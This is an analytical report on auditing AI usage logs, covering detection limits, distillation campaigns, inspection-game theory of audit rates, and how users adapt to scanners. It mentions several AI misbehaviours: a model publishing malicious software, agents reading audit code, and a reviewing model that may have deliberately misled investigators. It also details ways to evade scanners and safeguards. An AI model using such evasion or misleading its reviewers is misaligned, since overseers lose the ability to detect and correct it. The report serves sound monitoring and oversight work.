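None of these methods can detect an excess that is small compared with chance variation. At a 1% flag rate, a million records produce about 10,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 100. A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the count is 1.645 standard deviations above the expected number, so someone who adds 165 flags has an even chance of escaping notice.

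| Records | Ordinary flags | Extra flags that can hide | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 165 | 0.0165% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1,650 | 0.00165% |

For a service that handles a million requests a day, a test of one day's records can miss 165 extra flags, and a test of 100 days' records together can miss 1,650. Testing the 100 days together lowers the rate that can go undetected from 165 extra flags a day to 16.5, but the total that can go undetected grows with the square root of the number of records.

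Researchers found the same pattern in steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary files such as photographs. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that a file four times as large can carry only twice as much hidden text at the same risk of detection. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes a case closer to usage logs, in which someone spreads a message across some of the images in a large set and leaves the rest unchanged. The analyst pools weak evidence from many images, much as an auditor pools evidence from many accounts.

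*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root rule "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the amount that can be hidden grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover. According to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), the rule is not usable as it stands, since a message is much less secure in a uniform picture than in one with a lot of texture. By the same reasoning, odd requests should be easier to notice in a customer-service bot's logs than in a general chatbot's.

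For usage logs, an uncertain baseline is the more serious exception. Suppose the auditor can't tell whether the normal flag rate is 1.00% or 1.01%. In 100 million records, that difference is 10,000 flags, six times as many as chance variation alone could hide. The difference grows in proportion to the number of records. Beyond about 2.7 million records, it exceeds what chance could hide, and collecting more data helps little until the auditor has a better baseline.

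Auditors can detect more by reducing the noise. A scanner that flags 0.01% of ordinary records instead of 1% brings the number that can go unnoticed in 100 million back down to 165. Linking accounts helps even more, because auditors can then examine one group's records instead of the whole archive. The 50 accounts from the earlier example had 100 extra flags between them, which would probably go unnoticed in a million records but are unmistakable in the group's own 10,000.

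The limit matters more for some harms than for others. Sixteen requests a day for help with a biological weapon could lead to a catastrophe, and counting would never reveal them, so the auditor has to search for individual cases. Copying a model's abilities takes a very large number of requests, so the limit matters less there.

### Changes with innocent causes

A real change in the number of flags may not come from a change in anyone's conduct. The simplest other cause is growth in traffic. If requests rise by 10%, so do the flags, so the chart should compare each day's count with the number expected for that day's traffic.

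A change in the mix of users is harder to spot. Suppose the scanner flags 0.5% of coding requests and 3% of personal conversations. If coding makes up 80% of usage, the overall rate is 1.0%. If coding falls to 60%, the overall rate rises to 1.5%, though neither group's rate has changed. The auditor can chart the groups separately or recalculate each month's overall rate using the original 80/20 mix.

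The mix of requests also changes with the seasons, as when students stop asking about homework in July. Comparing with the same weeks of the previous year corrects for most of this, if the service was similar then. A new model can change the flag rate by behaving differently or merely by writing in a style that the scanner misclassifies. Charts for each model version show when a change began, but someone still has to read a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from the new version to tell which of these caused it.

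A change in the flag rate is often caused by the scanner itself. Suppose the rate was 1.0% in March and 1.3% in September, and a new scanner was introduced in June. An auditor can check by running the new scanner over the March transcripts. If it flags 1.25% of them, only 0.05 percentage points of the rise can come from a change in the traffic. Re-scoring requires the old text, which is another reason to keep a small random sample beyond the normal deletion date. If the old text won't be available, the next best option is to run both scanners side by side for a few weeks before switching.

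### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading providers forbid customers to use the outputs to build a competing model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had over 16 million exchanges with it in total.

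That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a single programmer could easily reach. The prompts also looked ordinary. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. The pattern became clear when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

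Several kinds of evidence linked the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its operation harder to recognise. Anthropic traced it through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly to a new model, so this would be weak evidence on its own.

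Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists similar signals from a US government advisory, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately. Whether such signals are suspicious depends on the product. Constant use, for example, is suspicious on a personal subscription but normal for a company's automated software.

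The September report added four more labs and much larger numbers:

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
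| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

The February figures have no stated period, and Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for this behaviour between the two reports, so the difference is not a measured rise. Some of the increase could be traffic that the older tools would have missed. Running the new classifiers on the logs from before February would help separate a real increase from better detection, if Anthropic still has the text.

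Shared proxy services complicate the totals further. One network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts and deliberately mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic does not explain how it excluded those customers from its count. In September, Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest at 150,000 exchanges, was too small to have much effect on its next model, but that the two larger campaigns may have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. If that is right, a campaign large enough to matter is also much easier to detect. The article adds that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

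### What outsiders could check

Almost all the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the accused labs are its competitors and its February post used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI had made similar allegations to a congressional committee earlier that month, according to the CNN report *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026), which supports the general claim but not Anthropic's figures.

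Stronger support came in September from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name six companies, five of which Anthropic had also accused. The advisory also covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the agencies can't have relied on Anthropic's logs alone. They recommend comparing activity across providers, because the accused companies spread their requests to avoid detection at any one of them. But the advisory also contains errors. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

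Outsiders can also examine the models the labs released. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the lab behind a text. The best models correctly named the lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but usually mistook the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. This fits the advisory's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude outputs. In the same test, models mistook text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's, although Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into three earlier Qwen versions. Desai and colleagues offer distillation only as a possible explanation. A model could also pick up Claude's style from text that other people generated and published.

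More formal tests are at an early stage. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train one set of small models on a teacher's written reasoning and another set only on correct answers. They then measure how well a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning to see which set the suspect resembles. The test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but the study used one small teacher and even smaller suspects. An outsider would struggle to apply the test to Claude because Anthropic conceals most of Claude's raw reasoning.

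*Watermark Basins* (2026) needs only ordinary access to the suspect model, but the teacher's developer must have built a watermark, a statistical pattern, into the teacher's text. Rewriting the text before training or training the suspect model further afterwards weakens the result.

Tests like these could at best show that one model learned from another. They can't confirm how many accounts or exchanges were used, and Anthropic's published counts are hard to reconcile. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* put the number of accounts at nearly 25,000. The September report gives 151 million exchanges for May to July. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million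 exchanges a day after 5 June, more than three times the earlier rate. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so this is possible. But Anthropic may instead have linked more accounts to Alibaba after June and added their earlier traffic to the total, and only someone with the logs could tell which happened.

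## Choosing how much to audit when the audited party responds

People who expect an audit may behave differently, so the amount of auditing can change the number of violations. The statistical methods described so far leave out this effect because they treat the conduct in a log as fixed. A branch of game theory called inspection games models this effect.

The field began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can check only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. The other side may tamper with the records to make detection less likely. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, list later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

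In what follows, an audit is a close review of a record or an account, whether a person or an expensive model does it.

### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a violation is worth $g$ to a user who gets away with it and costs the user $L$ if the auditor catches it. The auditor checks a random share $q$ of records, and an audit detects a violation with probability $s$. The chance of getting caught is $qs$, so the user can expect to gain

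$$(1-qs)\,g - qsL$$

A violation doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means

$$q \ge \frac{g}{s(g+L)}$$

*Timely inspection and deterrence* gives the same idea in words: inspections deter if breaking the rules promises the other party less than keeping them.

With $g = 1$, $L = 9$ and $s = 0.8$, auditing 12.5% of records is enough to deter violations. If users learn to disguise their violations and $s$ falls to 0.2, the auditor has to check 50%. At $s = 0.1$ the auditor has to check every record, and below that even checking every record is not enough.

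This condition also applies to a scanner that reads every transcript. Suppose its recall is 95%, but it produces so many false alarms that reviewers have time for only one flag in ten. A violation then leads to a penalty 9.5% of the time. That is below the 10% required in the example, so violating still brings a small expected gain.

$L$ is the violator's net loss if caught. After-the-fact review usually leaves the violator with whatever the violation produced, so a user who keeps a gain of 1 and then loses an account worth 10 has an $L$ of 9. If the account is worth less than the gain, losing it won't deter the user even if detection is certain.

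Raising the penalty looks like a less expensive way to deter violations than auditing more. According to Spengler, the economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with minimum detection. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay it plus a fee of up to $100. If a check always detects evasion and the full fee applies, checking about 4.8% of drivers is enough to make evading a $5 toll unprofitable.

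However, audits sometimes punish the wrong people. Suppose a service has a million honest users and an audit wrongly condemns 1% of those it checks. If the company audits 12.5% of them with a penalty of 9, 1,250 honest users lose 9 each. Raising the penalty to 999 lets the company cut its audits to 0.125%, and about 12 honest users then lose 999 each. The total harm is about the same, but it falls on very few people. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the same theory, points out that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

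Heavy penalties can also do damage even when nobody breaks the rules. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a hospital that audits its staff's access to patient records. Large fines might stop employees from snooping, but might also make the hospital an unpleasant place to work and lower its productivity. The model therefore counts harsher punishment as a loss to the auditor, who chooses the audit rates and the punishment together.

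### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

The deterrence condition assumes that the auditor sticks to $q$. Suppose instead that the auditor keeps asking whether more audits are worth their cost. An audit costs $c = 1$, and catching a violation is worth $b = 200$. If a share $v$ of records are violations, an audit brings in $vsb$ on average, so the auditor breaks even when

$$v = \frac{c}{sb} = \frac{1}{0.8 \times 200} = 0.625\%$$

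If fewer than 0.625% of records are violations, audits cost more than they bring in, and the auditor cuts back. Once the audit rate drops below 12.5%, violating becomes worthwhile again and violations rise. When they pass 0.625%, audits bring in more than they cost, and the auditor does more. The only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behavior, is when the auditor checks 12.5% of records and 0.625% of records are violations.

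The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for $v$. A heavier penalty lets the auditor do less work, but it leaves the violation rate where it was:

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0.625% |
| Loss if caught rises from 9 to 19 | 6.25% | 0.625% |
| Value of a catch rises from 200 to 400 | 12.5% | 0.313% |
| Detection falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | 50% | 2.5% |

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for police and speeding drivers. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed, unlike the chance of rain, which isn't affected by whether people go out. He called treating an opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island until he saw a footprint.

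The result is controversial. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using mainly British research on crime and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives to obey the law. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats the result as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy and re-examines it with methods from evolutionary biology.

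Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty could plausibly reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust. For usage logs, that adjustment could take fairly long. A company that sets its audit budget once a year might see fewer violations until the next budget, when someone notices that the audits are finding very little.

### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The auditor can do much better by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it. Maschler introduced this idea in 1966 as "inspector leadership", and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended it to inspections over many periods. The audit rate is the same as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the audited party now complies.

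Suppose an undetected violation costs the company 300 and a detected one costs it 100, so that a catch is still worth 200. For 10,000 records, the two situations compare as follows:

| | No commitment | Commitment to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1,250 | 1,300 |
| Violations | 62.5 | 0 |
| Violations caught | 6.25 | 0 |
| Total cost to the company | 18,750 | 1,300 |

(At exactly 12.5%, violating and complying are equally good for the user, so the company goes slightly higher.)

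Keeping the promise is the hard part, because the company pays for 1,300 audits that find nothing, and a manager could save the money by cancelling them. If users expect the audits to be cancelled, they have no reason to comply. Von Stengel notes that the inspector needs real power to commit to inspecting, because the best response to an obedient party is to stop. He imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides whether to inspect, with odds that others can verify.

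A company could build something similar for its logs. Before each month begins, it gives an outside party the hash of a long secret random number. After the month ends, a program combines that number with each record's identifier, hashes the result, and selects the 13% of records with the lowest hashes. The company later reveals the number, and the outside party checks that it matches the original hash and that someone audited every selected record. The company can't choose convenient records or skip audits undetected, and users can't predict the selection.

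Commitment also makes penalties useful again. Das and colleagues prove that when the auditor commits first, a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit can only help it, even if the audited parties respond in the worst way for the auditor. In the example, raising $L$ from 9 to 19 halves the audits needed to prevent violations.

The auditor must also want users to comply, which depends on how the company pays its audit staff. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) found that rewarding an inspector who moves first can lead to more violations. Rewards could backfire if, for example, an audit team earns 200 per catch and bears none of the harm from violations. At an audit rate of 13%, no user gains by violating, so the team catches nobody and earns nothing. At 12%, every user gains by violating, and the team could earn 192,000 from 960 catches in 10,000 records. Paying auditors for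 completing the promised audits well is safer.

### Audits that the other side can see coming

In Dresher's original game, the inspector has a few inspections to spread over many periods. The other side can count them, so it can violate freely after the last one. Suppose a company can afford one deep audit a year, the audit always detects a violation in the month it covers, and the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain from a violation. By von Stengel's formula, the audit should have a 1 in 21 chance of falling in each month from January to November and a 10 in 21 chance of falling in December. The auditor saves the audit for December nearly half the time because it no longer deters violations once the other side has seen it happen.

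Dresher assumes that an inspector can detect only what happens during the inspection. Stored logs weaken this assumption, because an auditor in December can still read January's transcripts if the company has kept them. If the company keeps a full year of records, an audit can catch a violation from any month until the year is over, but if it keeps only 30 days, a user who sees no audit begin within a month of a violation has probably escaped detection.

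*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its system 12 times, while an auditor checks four of the reports. The company overstates the figure by five percentage points whenever it thinks it can. If it knows which four reports the auditor will check, it tells the truth in those and is never caught. If it knows only that the auditor will pick four at random, the auditor catches it in all 30 simulated runs. On average, this happens by the second or third report if the company always overstates, and by about the third if it tries to guess which reports will be checked.

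Stricter follow-up didn't help when the company knew the audit schedule. Under one policy, the auditor would audit every later report after finding a suspicious gap, but the company reported honestly whenever an audit was scheduled, so the auditor never found one.

The simulated company could also mislead the auditor under a secret schedule by cutting the evidence behind its figure from 1,000 cases to 100. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to about 10, so the auditor could no longer distinguish a five-point overstatement from sampling error. When the auditor required at least 500 cases, the first audit exposed the tactic. An auditor of usage logs should similarly set a minimum sample size in advance, rather than let the audited party decide how many transcripts to hand over.

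The data were artificial, and the simulated company followed fixed rules without weighing gains and losses. The results show which loopholes exist under those rules, but not how often real companies would use them.

### Random or risk-targeted selection

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) says an inspector aims to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as surely and quickly as possible. Targeted audits are usually better at detecting violations on any given day, but random audits are better at deterring them because any activity could be audited.

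Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and can audit 2,000 of them each quarter. A risk score marks 2,000 accounts as high-risk, and 100 of these are violators. Another 80 violators are among the 8,000 ordinary accounts. When a violator is audited, the audit detects the violation 80% of the time.

| Plan | High-risk accounts audited | Ordinary accounts audited | Violators caught now | Caught if all violators learn to look ordinary |
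|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targeted | 2,000 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| All random | 400 | 1,600 | 29 | 29 |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 48 | 18 |

The mixed plan audits a random 12.5% of all accounts, or 1,250 accounts, of which about 250 are high-risk. The other 750 audits go to additional high-risk accounts. The mixed plan catches 32 fewer violators this quarter than targeting alone, but every account faces at least the 12.5% chance of an audit that deters a violation with $g = 1$ and $L = 9$. Under targeting alone, someone who knows how to keep a low score faces no risk of an audit.

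Those 750 extra audits are still useful because some users have more to gain than others. A 12.5% audit rate deters users who stand to gain up to 1, while the 50% rate for high-risk accounts deters those who stand to gain up to 6.

The random audits also give an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. In the mixed plan, the auditor would expect to catch 18 violators among the 1,250 random accounts, or 1.44%. Dividing by the 80% detection rate gives 1.8%, the true share. Targeted audits alone would find violations in 4% of the accounts they covered, but the auditor would learn nothing about the other 8,000. If the company then used the targeted results to update its risk score, the score would keep selecting the same kinds of account.

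It also makes sense to audit valuable targets more often, even if their users have done nothing suspicious. Blocki and colleagues choose a rate for each target, assuming the violator will pick the most attractive one. Suppose 1,000 records offer a violator a gain of 3 and 9,000 offer a gain of 1. The valuable records need an audit rate of 31.25% and the rest need 12.5%, for a total of about 1,440 audits. A uniform rate high enough to protect the valuable records would take 3,125 audits.

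Das and colleagues found that adjusting these audit rates after each round of reports gives no advantage over setting them in advance. Their proof assumes, among other things, a population so large that no single member affects the totals. An operator with thousands of accounts could break that assumption by flooding one category with harmless traffic and drawing audits away from another.

Restrictions on reviewers can also create places where misuse is less likely to be caught. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who may each examine only some targets, such as managers who check only their own staff. If only a few specially cleared reviewers may read health-care transcripts, and they have time for 5% of them, health-care accounts fall below the 12.5% rate no matter how many other reviewers the company has.

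Another choice is whether to examine many accounts lightly or a few thoroughly. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that the answer depends on how quickly extra effort improves detection. Suppose an auditor has two accounts to check and enough time to investigate one fully. If half an investigation finds only a quarter of violations, as it might when the evidence is scattered across a long agent run, the auditor should pick one account at random and investigate it fully. A violation in either account then has a 50% chance of being detected instead of 25%. If half an investigation finds 70% of violations, the auditor should split the time evenly.

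On a large service, random audits of individual transcripts become too infrequent to deter a single violation. Auditing 12.5% of 100 million transcripts would take 12.5 million audits, which would cost about $1.25 million if a model did them at 10 cents each, and far more if people did them. Auditing 0.2% is more affordable, but a user who commits one violation then has only a 0.16% chance of getting caught. A user who commits 1,000 violations has about an 80% chance. Infrequent random audits are therefore more useful against bulk abuse, provided that the penalty for getting caught exceeds what the operator has already gained.

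### Publishing the rules or keeping them secret

People can respond only to the audit rate they think the company uses. If the company audits 12.5% of accounts but users think it audits 2%, violating will look worthwhile to them. The company then pays for the audits without getting the deterrence. Avenhaus and colleagues describe leadership as announcing a strategy and committing to it.

Blocki and colleagues also argue that audits, like encryption, should remain secure when the method is public. Computer security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that works only while attackers don't know the method. Users may discover a secret method by watching which accounts get closed, and an AI agent may be able to read the code directly, as OpenAI's internal coding agents could.

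The comparison with encryption is only partly right. Encryption methods can be public because each user has a secret key, but a scanner that looks for web addresses has no key. Anyone who knows the rule can keep addresses out of the transcript. If publishing the rule cuts the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.2, it quadruples the auditing needed. Anthropic keeps Clio's exact number of clusters secret for a similar reason.

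A random draw, however, works much like a key. Everyone can know that the company audits 12.5% of accounts, as long as nobody can predict which ones. The company can therefore decide separately what to publish about each part of the audit:

| Part of the audit | Effect of publishing it | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct and penalties | Users know what to avoid and what it would cost them | Publish |
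| Overall audit rate | Deters if the rate is high enough | Publish, and let outsiders verify it |
| Which records the auditor will draw | Lets users behave only when it matters | Keep secret until the audit is over |
| Scanner prompts and score thresholds | Makes evasion easier | Keep secret from users, but show a trusted outside reviewer |

Keeping scanners secret makes it harder for honest users to challenge a flag, because they may not know what caused it. A company can help by explaining the evidence to them during an appeal, though determined violators could use appeals to learn what triggers a flag.

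A company with a weak audit is safer assuming that details of the audit will leak. Keeping the audit rate secret could lead users to overestimate it for a while, but those who repeatedly break the rules without consequences will probably work out the truth. If the auditor expects a leak to reduce the probability of detection from 0.8 to 0.5, the audit rate needed for deterrence is 20%, so the budget should allow for that rate from the start.

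### Evidence from Danish tax audits

Experiments can test whether people respond to audit rates. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports one of the best-known, run with the Danish tax authority. The researchers observed 42,784 taxpayers in 2007 and 2008, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by NBER, an American economics research organisation.

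The authority thoroughly audited a random half of the taxpayers and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Because the audits and letters were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute later differences in behaviour to them.

People who had been audited later reported substantially more of the income that only they could report. Kleven and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the audits raised people's estimate of the chance of detection. The letters also increased reported income, especially when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This fits the deterrence condition well, since the letters changed people's beliefs about $q$ without changing the penalty.

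The baseline audits also showed that most evasion was in self-reported income. A working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3% for income that third parties such as employers also report, and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties reported about 95% of all income. On these figures, evasion came to about 2% of all income, and nearly nine-tenths of it was in self-reported income.

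Third-party reporting wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the two kinds of income could explain part of that gap. Still, a difference of 0.3% against 37% is large enough to suggest that records from independent sources can reduce misreporting more than extra audits of self-reports can. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an employer's report would be a payment processor's record or a gateway's list of connections.

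The experiment is only a rough guide to how AI users would respond to audits. A Danish taxpayer has one legal identity and faces an authority that can collect fines years later, while someone with a free chatbot account may face neither constraint.

### When penalties are weak or mean nothing

Closing an account costs the user little if a new one is easy to get. With $g = 1$ and $s = 0.8$, the audit rate needed to deter rises quickly as the loss shrinks:

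| Loss if caught | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.1 | No rate is enough |

Alibaba moved quickly to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed the first, which suggests that its loss was near the bottom of this table. Against users like Alibaba, a company can do more by raising $L$ or lowering $g$ than by adding audits. Linking accounts raises $L$, because an operator can then lose the whole pool after one discovery. Strict limits on new accounts lower $g$, because each replacement account produces less before the company closes it.

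Users also differ in how much they would lose from a closed account. A bank that relies on a model for its daily business would lose a lot, so a modest audit rate may be enough to deter it. If the company used a single average value of $L$ for all users, it would probably audit the bank too much and disposable accounts too little.

It is unclear whether $L$ means anything for an AI model. A company can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, but only after the run in question, and the model may not consider those consequences when it acts. Penalties matter even less if the model doesn't think it is breaking a rule. When Mythos 5 published malicious software, it repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning, so a threat to punish attacks on real systems might not have changed its decision.

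If a model doesn't respond to audits, treating it as a strategic opponent is the reverse of Tsebelis's fallacy. The auditor should then treat its violation rate like the chance of rain and choose audits for the violations they can find. With $s = 0.8$ and $b = 200$, the expected benefit of an audit is 3.2 if 2% of runs are violations, which is more than its cost of 1. At 0.1%, the expected benefit is only 0.16. But the value of catching a violation should include every later violation that the company prevents by fixing the model, so even a rare fault can justify many audits if the model is about to run millions of times.

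The people who build and deploy the model can still respond to incentives. A penalty for leaving a test environment open to the internet would give the operator a reason to check its settings, whether or not the risk of detection changes the model's behavior.

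## Keeping detection reliable as the audited party adapts

Users who expect an audit can keep breaking the rules but change what their transcripts look like, so that a scanner no longer recognises the violations. The number of flags then falls, and an auditor who looks only at flags may wrongly report that violations have fallen.

### Three explanations for a falling count

Suppose a service stores a million transcripts a month, and 10,000 of them show misuse. Its scanner has a recall of 80%, so it catches 8,000 cases a month after reviewers discard the false alarms. Six months later, it catches only 4,400 a month.

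Misuse may really have fallen by 45%, to 5,500 cases. But it may also be as common as before, if the users behind 60% of the cases have changed their habits and the scanner now catches only 20% of theirs. Its overall recall is then

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

and 44% of 10,000 is also 4,400. Or the users behind 4,500 of the cases may have moved to another company's model, which makes the log cleaner without reducing the harm.

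Testing the scanner again on its original reference set can't separate these explanations. The set holds only old cases, and the scanner still finds 80% of them. An auditor who corrects the 4,400 with that outdated recall will estimate 5,500 cases whichever explanation is true. Other measurements do differ:

| Monthly figure | At the start | Users stopped | Users hid it | Users went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
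| True cases in the log | 10,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| Cases the scanner catches | 8,000 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Recall on the old reference set | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cases in 5,000 random transcripts | 50 | 28 | 50 | 28 |
| Share of a second scanner's cases that the first also catches | 80% | 80% | 44% | 80% |
| Complaints from victims | 200 | 110 | 200 | 200 |

The random sample is the most direct check, as long as the readers don't know which transcripts the scanner flagged. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7 by chance, and a count of 28 by about 5, so 5,000 transcripts are usually enough to distinguish the two counts.

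Random samples are impractical for rare misuse, so a second scanner is a better check. It can have low recall, because the auditor only needs some confirmed cases that were found without the first scanner. The share of those cases that the first scanner also catches estimates its current recall. The estimate will be too high if both scanners miss the same kinds of cases, so the second should preferably run on another developer's model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) instead had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

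Only evidence from outside the log can show that users have moved their misuse elsewhere. Useful sources include victims' complaints, fraud reports from banks and findings from other companies. These reports arrive late, and publicity can increase complaints even when the amount of misuse hasn't changed, so they are better for checking a trend than for measuring it.

Planted cases must resemble the audited party's current conduct to test whether the scanner still works after that party adapts. In the example, the scanner would find 80% of cases planted in the old style but only 20% of those in the new style. Whoever writes the planted cases should therefore start from recently confirmed cases, especially ones the scanner missed.

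### A model of scanners that people respond to

Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters described this problem formally in *Strategic Classification* (2016). One player, the jury, announces a classifier. The other, the contestant, has true features $x$ and can present different ones, $y$, at a cost $c(x,y)$. In a slightly simplified version, $f(y)$ is 1 if the classifier lets the contestant pass and 0 if it doesn't, and the contestant chooses the $y$ that maximises

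$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

The jury wants its verdict on $y$ to be correct for $x$. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the two are the same.

For example, a scanner might score each account from 0 to 10 and flag those with 6 or more. In this example, all violators have true scores of at least 6, and all honest users have lower ones. If lowering a score by one point cancels half the benefit of avoiding a flag, nobody will lower theirs by more than two points.

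| True score | Accounts | Flagged at 6, if nobody responds | Flagged at 6, if everyone responds | Flagged at 4, if everyone responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to just under 6 | 3,000 honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to just under 8 | 200 violators | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 8 to 10 | 100 violators | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Once users respond, a threshold of 6 catches only a third of the violators. Lowering it to 4 catches all of them again, because the other 200 would have to reduce their scores by more than two points. But 3,000 honest users would also have to change harmless habits to avoid a flag, and most of them probably won't know they need to, so the auditor would have up to 3,000 false alarms to deal with.

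An auditor can also look for a sign of adaptation without reading any transcripts. In the example, the threshold is 6, and the 200 violators who respond all end up just below it. If a cluster of accounts has appeared just below the threshold since the scanner was new, the auditor has good reason to read some of their transcripts.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier for some cost functions, but that the problem can be computationally intractable for cost functions in general. Their model also assumes that contestants know the classifier and that the jury knows the contestants' cost function, which describes how hard each change is for them. An auditor of usage logs rarely knows this, but can still prefer evidence that is hard to alter. A user can reword a request in seconds, but removing a payment or a network connection from the record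 is much harder if the violation depends on it.

### What banned users did next

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe users who changed their behaviour after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that scam centres "very often" try to restart with some changes. Some also asked ChatGPT to remove a well-known stylistic sign of AI writing from their messages. They were probably trying to hide their use of AI from victims and the public rather than from OpenAI, which could see the requests.

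Other users prepare for enforcement before it happens. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports. The reports discussed how social media platforms detect coordinated accounts and how to keep accounts active for longer.

In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and it changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

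Misuse can also move between one company's models. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked such work. An auditor who tracked this misuse only on the newest model would see it disappear. After Zhipu gave up on copying the security skills of Anthropic's Fable model, it turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

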